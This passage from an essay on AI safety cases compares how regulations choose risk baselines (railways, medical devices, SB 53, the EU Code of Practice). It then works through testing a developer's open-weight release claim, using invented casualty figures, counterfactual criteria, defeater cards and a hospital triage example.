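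The exception for models already on the market resembles the American treatment of devices sold before 1976. It should do less harm than the American rule, because the developer must still consider whether the old model's risks are acceptable, and older models are less capable. If a reference model later loses its status, a developer that relied on it has six months to find another or meet the full requirements.

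California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. It defines these risks partly by scale, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition leaves out risks from information that a model provides if the public can already get it in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data.

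Because of those last words, if five chatbots explain how to make a toxin and no book or website does, none of the five developers can use the other four as an excuse. The law's baseline is therefore close to a pre-AI one, but it can change over time. If someone posts a chatbot's instructions on a public website, those instructions may become part of the baseline.

The exclusion is also broader in one way than the baseline of an uplift trial. In Anthropic's trial of written plans, people with Claude Opus 4 did much better than people with only the internet. If every fact in the better plans was online somewhere, a developer could try to exclude the risk even though the model clearly helped. But the exclusion covers information, and a model that works out why a particular experiment failed gives help that no website offers in similar form. How far the exclusion extends will depend on how regulators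 and courts separate information from this kind of help.

### Who chooses, what qualifies and when it changes

The rules differ most on three points:

| Rule | Who picks the baseline | Must it be acceptable? | Does it change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU railway regulation | The company | Yes, in use and for approval today | Yes, as approval standards change |
| French GAME | The company, subject to outside review | Yes, with a good record | Yes, each project must consider current engineering practice |
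| US 510(k) | The company, subject to FDA review | No, only legally on sale | Only as companies cite newer predicates |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Parliament | Yes for the careful driver, no for existing roads | The driver standard is fixed, but road safety changes |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | Yes | Yes, if the reference loses its status |
| California's SB 53 | The legislature | No | Yes, as more information becomes public |

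The main weakness of 510(k) is that a device manufacturer may choose to compare its device with a product that nobody would approve as new. Railway companies also choose their comparison, but only from systems that a regulator would approve today, so even the most convenient choice should be reasonably safe. If a regulator could add only one condition to an AI developer's comparison, requiring a baseline that the regulator would approve today would probably do more good than taking the choice away.

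Legislatures can also choose a bad comparison. SB 53 stops developers from using one another's models as a baseline, but it accepts any dangerous information that is already public and lets that baseline grow without anyone deciding that it should. In France, by contrast, later projects should find the comparison harder to pass, because engineering practice normally becomes stricter over time.

French practice also comes closest to requiring developers to compare their system with the same system plus an available safeguard, which is the comparison they have least reason to make. If the chatbot's safeguard had become standard in the industry, a developer under a rule like GAME would have to switch it on or justify leaving it off, even if last year's version had run without it for two years and harmed nobody. If no standard or official guide mentioned the safeguard yet, a reviewer applying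 the rule would have much less reason to ask about it.

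## Testing one safety claim step by step

Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a new model, so that anyone can download and run it. It says: "Releasing this model's weights adds no meaningful risk, because comparable models are already public." OpenAI and Reflection AI have argued along similar lines for models of their own, and such claims can be sound. A reviewer could test this one in eight steps:

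1. Restate the claim as a contrast between two outcomes.
2. Name the decision that the comparison is meant to inform.
3. List the other defensible baselines.
4. Ask which precautions were available.
5. Check that the alternative would really have happened and that it really is a substitute.
6. Recalculate the result under each baseline.
7. Add the result to a running total across releases.
8. Record what would defeat the claim.

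Courts, researchers, accident investigators and regulators already use methods like these separately, but nobody has validated the combination. A reviewer could follow all eight steps and still reach the wrong answer.

The example uses one set of invented numbers, the expected deaths per year from one kind of misuse:

| Situation | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|
| No modern AI models | 10 |
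| Existing models only | 14 |
| New model added, with restricted access | 14.1 |
| New model added, with its weights released | 15 |

Restricted access means the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, checks who is using the model and blocks people who misuse it. Real estimates would be much rougher than these, but treating these as exact lets us see how far two people can disagree when they accept all the same facts.

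### The contrast and the decision

The developer's sentence gives a conclusion and a reason but no checkable comparison. Restated as a comparison, it reads, "If we release the weights, we expect 15 deaths a year from this kind of misuse, rather than 14 if we release nothing."

The restatement shows how vague the original claim was. "No meaningful risk" now means one extra death a year, but the developer has not said how many deaths would be meaningful. "Comparable" could refer to test scores or to usefulness to a criminal. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist of such faults, including the use of one word in two senses. For example, "uplift" may have a stricter meaning in a safety case's main claims than in the claims that support them. Here, the developer might show that the models have comparable test scores and conclude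 that they are comparably dangerous.

The developer is deciding whether to release these weights now. Existing models will stay public either way, so 14 is a fair baseline for measuring the effect of the developer's choice. A legislature deciding how to regulate open-weight models in general would find the 10 more useful, because its rules can affect a whole series of releases.

The options also differ in whether the developer can reverse them. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and the AI company Z.AI point out in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a company can open a closed model later but cannot undo an open release. If the developer doubts its estimates, it therefore has a reason to start with restricted access and decide whether to release the weights when it knows more.

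### Other baselines and available precautions

The developer compared its release with existing models. Two other baselines are also defensible: the world without modern AI, and the same new model with restricted access. Restricting access is a precaution the developer did not take, so the reviewer can assess it as a court would, by changing only the disputed decision. Restricted access would lead to 14.1 deaths instead of 15, so the developer could avoid 0.9 deaths.

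Some precautions are no longer available by the time of release. Feakins and colleagues mention, for example, changes to a model's training that would limit what it can do with chemical or biological weapons. A reviewer who arrives when the model is finished can't request those changes without asking the developer to retrain it, but can ask whether anyone considered them earlier and, if so, why they decided against them.

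Restricted access also has drawbacks. Concordia AI and Z.AI list several benefits of open weights, such as letting organisations run a model without sending sensitive data elsewhere and letting researchers study its internal workings. The developer may be able to show that such benefits justify 0.9 deaths a year, but it must measure them against the same baseline as the harm. If existing public models would help attackers almost as much as the new one, they would probably help hospitals and researchers almost as much too. A developer that claims its model adds little for attackers but a lot for hospitals needs to explain why.

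### Would attackers really use another model?

Suppose attacks using the new model would cause 2 deaths a year, but half of these deaths would have happened anyway because the attackers would have used an existing model. The release then adds 1 death a year, raising the total from 14 to 15. If all the attackers would have succeeded with an existing model, the release would add no deaths and the developer would be right, but if none would have, it would add 2.

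The claim therefore depends on Williams and colleagues' conditions for substitution: attackers know about the other model, can easily switch to it and would gain nothing from using both. It also depends on the model's size. Concordia AI and Z.AI note that the largest open-weight models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run, so their risk is concentrated among well-resourced groups. People who can't run those models could run a smaller one with the same test scores.

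Political scientists have a similar problem, because they can't rerun history to see what would have happened. In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for judging such arguments. Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones*, goes through them one by one. They can be applied to the developer's claim as follows:

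- **Clarity.** The argument should specify what changes and what result follows. Here, the change is whether people can download this model, and the result is deaths from one kind of misuse.
- **Logical consistency.** The supporting assumptions must not undermine the imagined change. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that the American economy would have grown almost as fast in the nineteenth century without railways, partly because people would have invented the car engine sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a country able to build cars would have built railways as well. Similarly, a developer may argue that competition forces every company to release its models, so holding back is pointless. It then has to explain why it is free to hold back and its rivals are not.
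- **Minimal rewriting of history.** The argument should alter as few known facts as possible. Restricted access changes one company's decision, while a world without modern AI changes several years of history. Virmajoki doesn't think this rule is universal, since a far-fetched change can still help to explain something, but he agrees that such changes are harder to assess. The figure of 10 is therefore useful but less certain than the others.
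- **Consistency with theory.** The links in the argument should fit well-established knowledge, such as what criminologists know about how offenders change their methods.
- **Consistency with statistics.** They should also fit the available data, including the results of uplift trials.
- **Testable implications.** The assumptions should lead to other predictions that somebody can check. If attackers switch easily, then misuse that a company blocked on an earlier model should soon have appeared on other models. If it mostly stopped, the developer has overestimated substitution.

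Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, considers some of these criteria too strict, because the social sciences have few established theories for a counterfactual to be consistent with. The objection is reasonable here too, because there is no established theory of how criminals choose between AI models. Lebow keeps the criteria of clarity and consistency but adds requirements about side effects.

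One of his examples is the claim that Richard Nixon, had he been president in 1962, would have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba. But Nixon might also have sent American forces to overthrow Castro the year before, leaving no missiles to bomb. Similarly, a developer may say that a rival will soon release a similar model anyway. But a rival that plans to build on the developer's weights, or that would release its own model only in response, might release nothing if the developer held back.

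Lebow also asks whether later events would have cancelled out the change. Suppose a rival would release an equivalent model in six months, whatever the developer does. The developer's release would add one death a year for half a year, or 0.5 deaths. If no rival released an equivalent model for three years, the developer's release would add 3 deaths. If a rival's release is only possible, it should count in proportion to its probability, for the same reason that likelihood matters in the psychologists' formula for counterfactual potency.

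Even if the existing models pass all these tests, they are only a realistic baseline. The European railway rule would also require that they qualify for a regulator's approval today.

### Which number answers which question

The reviewer can now recalculate the result under each baseline:

| Question | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How much does this release add to what is already public? | 15 with 14 | 1 more death a year, or 7% |
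| How much have AI models added altogether? | 15 with 10 | 5 more, or 50% |
| How much could the developer avoid by restricting access? | 15 with 14.1 | 0.9, or 6% of the total |
| How much harm should public authorities prepare for? | No comparison | 15 |

The developer can quote 7% and a critic 50%, and both figures are correct. But 4 of the 5 extra deaths in the critic's figure come from models that are already public, so it would be unfair to blame this developer for all 5.

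The 0.9 is the most useful figure for choosing between the two forms of release. It is 6% of all the deaths but 90% of the deaths that the release would add. A reader cannot infer it from the developer's original sentence.

Whether the claim passes depends on what counts as "meaningful". It would pass if the limit were a 10% rise over existing models, and fail if the limit were half a death a year. Because the developer set no limit, the claim is too vague to accept. A better version would be: "Releasing the weights would lead to about one more death a year than releasing nothing, and 0.9 more than restricting access. We think the benefits that only open weights can provide are worth this." People may disagree with it, but they can see what the developer is asking them to accept.

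### The running total

After this release, the next developer's baseline is 15 expected deaths a year. Suppose four more releases follow and each raises the risk by the same proportion, about 7%. Expected deaths reach 19.8 a year, almost twice as many as in the world without AI. If all five models were instead released with restricted access, and each raised the risk by 0.7%, as this one would, the total would be 14.5. The gap between the two policies grows from 0.9 deaths a year at the first review to 5.3 at the fifth.

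The reviewer should estimate the total again each time instead of multiplying automatically. A new model may mostly replace older ones, or better defences may bring the total down. The total could also rise abruptly if one company's weak protections led many others to lower theirs at the same time, which Williams and colleagues warn might happen.

Each developer can keep a running total for its own models, but the industry-wide total is the one that matters. Developers' published figures can't simply be added up because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, the companies don't share a baseline. A regulator or an industry body would have to choose a shared baseline and keep the record. As a more modest first step, Alaga and Chen ask each developer to specify whether its baseline includes existing AI models.

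### What would defeat the claim

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) divides defeaters, the doubts that could undo a claim, into three kinds:

- **Rebutting defeaters** are reasons to think the claim is false. For example, police might find that several groups had failed with existing models and succeeded with this one.
- **Undermining defeaters** are reasons to distrust the evidence. The developer may have tested its model with the safeguards on, although anyone who downloads the weights can remove them.
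- **Undercutting defeaters** are gaps in the reasoning. Even if two models have the same test scores, it doesn't follow that attackers could use either one.

A doubt is easy to lose if somebody mentions it in a meeting and nobody writes it down. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, reviewed 46 papers, found that engineers record defeaters inconsistently, and designed a standard card for them. One of their examples is a claim that a drone can fly safely in the current wind, which fails if there is unexpected turbulence higher up. A shortened card for the open-weight claim might read:

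| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| What | Some attackers who can't run existing models could run this one |
| When | Raised two months before the planned release |
| Who | An outside reviewer who studies online crime |
| Why | If true, fewer attackers would otherwise have used another model, and the release adds more than 1 death a year |
| Where | Applies to the small version, which runs on a laptop |
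| How | Release only the full-size version. Some doubt remains, because others could make a smaller copy. Review again if one appears |

Gohar and colleagues also recommend recording the doubts that reviewers rejected and why they rejected them, so that later reviewers can check whether those reasons still hold. They have tried the cards on only two systems and have not yet studied how well other people can use them.

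Small doubts about the parts of a claim add up. Barrett and colleagues examined a seven-part fragment of a safety case about hacking, in which every part had to be true. To be 95% confident in the whole fragment, they needed to be about 99.3% confident in each part (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). The open-weight claim also has several parts, including that the models are equally capable, that attackers can switch between them and that the tests were reliable. Few reviewers could honestly say they were 99% sure of any of these.

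The last line of the card is a particular problem for open weights because it assumes that somebody can act on what they learn. With restricted access, the developer could respond to a new defeater by blocking users or withdrawing the model, but it can do neither once the weights are public. Important doubts therefore need an answer before release, or the developer needs a larger margin of safety, which Concordia AI and Z.AI recommend. Monitoring is often missing even where it is possible. Lee and colleagues found that at most about 10% of the studies they reviewed connected safety claims to monitoring after release.

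### A comparison that passes

The same steps can also support a favourable comparison. Suppose a hospital receives messages from patients overnight. A filter forwards messages containing phrases such as "chest pain" to the doctor on duty, and the rest wait until morning. The hospital wants to replace the filter with an AI model. Its doctors reread 10,000 old messages and found 200 that were urgent. The filter had missed 40 of these and the AI model missed 12. Both raised about the same number of false alarms.

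The contrast is 12 missed messages instead of 40, and the hospital is deciding whether to replace the filter with the model. The filter is a realistic alternative because the hospital would keep using it if it rejected the model. The model is also a full substitute, since every message would go through one or the other.

The hospital looked for better options. Nurses reading every message would probably miss fewer urgent ones, but the hospital had advertised the night jobs for a year without filling them. Running the filter and the model together would have missed only 9 urgent messages, but it nearly doubled the false alarms, which would have left more messages than the doctor could have read. The hospital recorded both findings, so a reviewer can check that these options were unavailable and not just inconvenient.

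The change also lowers the running total because the model replaces a source of error instead of adding one. The hospital's list of defeaters includes a supplier update and messages in languages that were rare in the sample. The hospital rereads some messages every month and can switch back to the filter if the model gets worse. The 12 missed messages are still serious, and the hospital should find out why the model missed them. But it has good reason to say that rejecting the model would have meant missing another 28.

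### Fixing the baseline before the results

Reviewers can also choose baselines selectively. A reviewer who opposes open weights could report only the 50% figure, and one who depends on the developer for work could report only the 7% figure.

Barrett and colleagues propose countering bias by having people with the opposite aim challenge the developer, much as a prosecutor challenges a defence lawyer. They cite a case in which outside reviewers of a missile defence system found a risk of accidental launch. However, the two sides' biases may not cancel out, especially if the developer has more money, staff and information than its critics.

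A stronger protection is for both sides to fix the baselines before either knows the results, as medical researchers do when they register a trial's main outcome before it starts. For the open-weight claim, they would write down the decision, the baselines, the method for estimating how many attackers would switch, and the limit on added risk. If they agreed that the new model could add no more than half a death a year to the 14, releasing the weights would fail because it adds 1, and restricted access would pass because it adds 0.1. The developer could not switch to a 10% limit after seeing the figures, and a critic could not reject restricted access on the grounds that total deaths would still be 41% higher than without AI.

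They should also agree on the exact wording of the question. Lebow describes an experiment in which he and Tetlock asked foreign policy experts when a peaceful outcome to the Cuban missile crisis became inevitable, and when all the more violent outcomes became impossible. Logically, the two questions have the same answer, but the experts thought events could have gone differently for longer when they answered the second.

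New facts may justify a new baseline later. Whoever proposes it should explain why, mark it as a late addition and still publish the result under the original baseline.

Timing is the main practical difficulty. A developer usually knows roughly how its model compares with others long before formal review, so an agreement made just before release may come too late. An agreement before training would be better, because the developer can still change the training data or plan for restricted access. After an accident, everybody already knows the result, but reviewers can rely on a standard that existed beforehand, such as Britain's "careful and competent driver", or appoint someone to choose the baseline before learning how badly anyone was hurt.

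A developer and a friendly reviewer could agree on a lenient baseline from the start, so fixing a baseline early doesn't make it a good one. One remedy is to publish the list of baselines before testing begins, let outsiders propose additions, and have the reviewer explain any refusal in writing.
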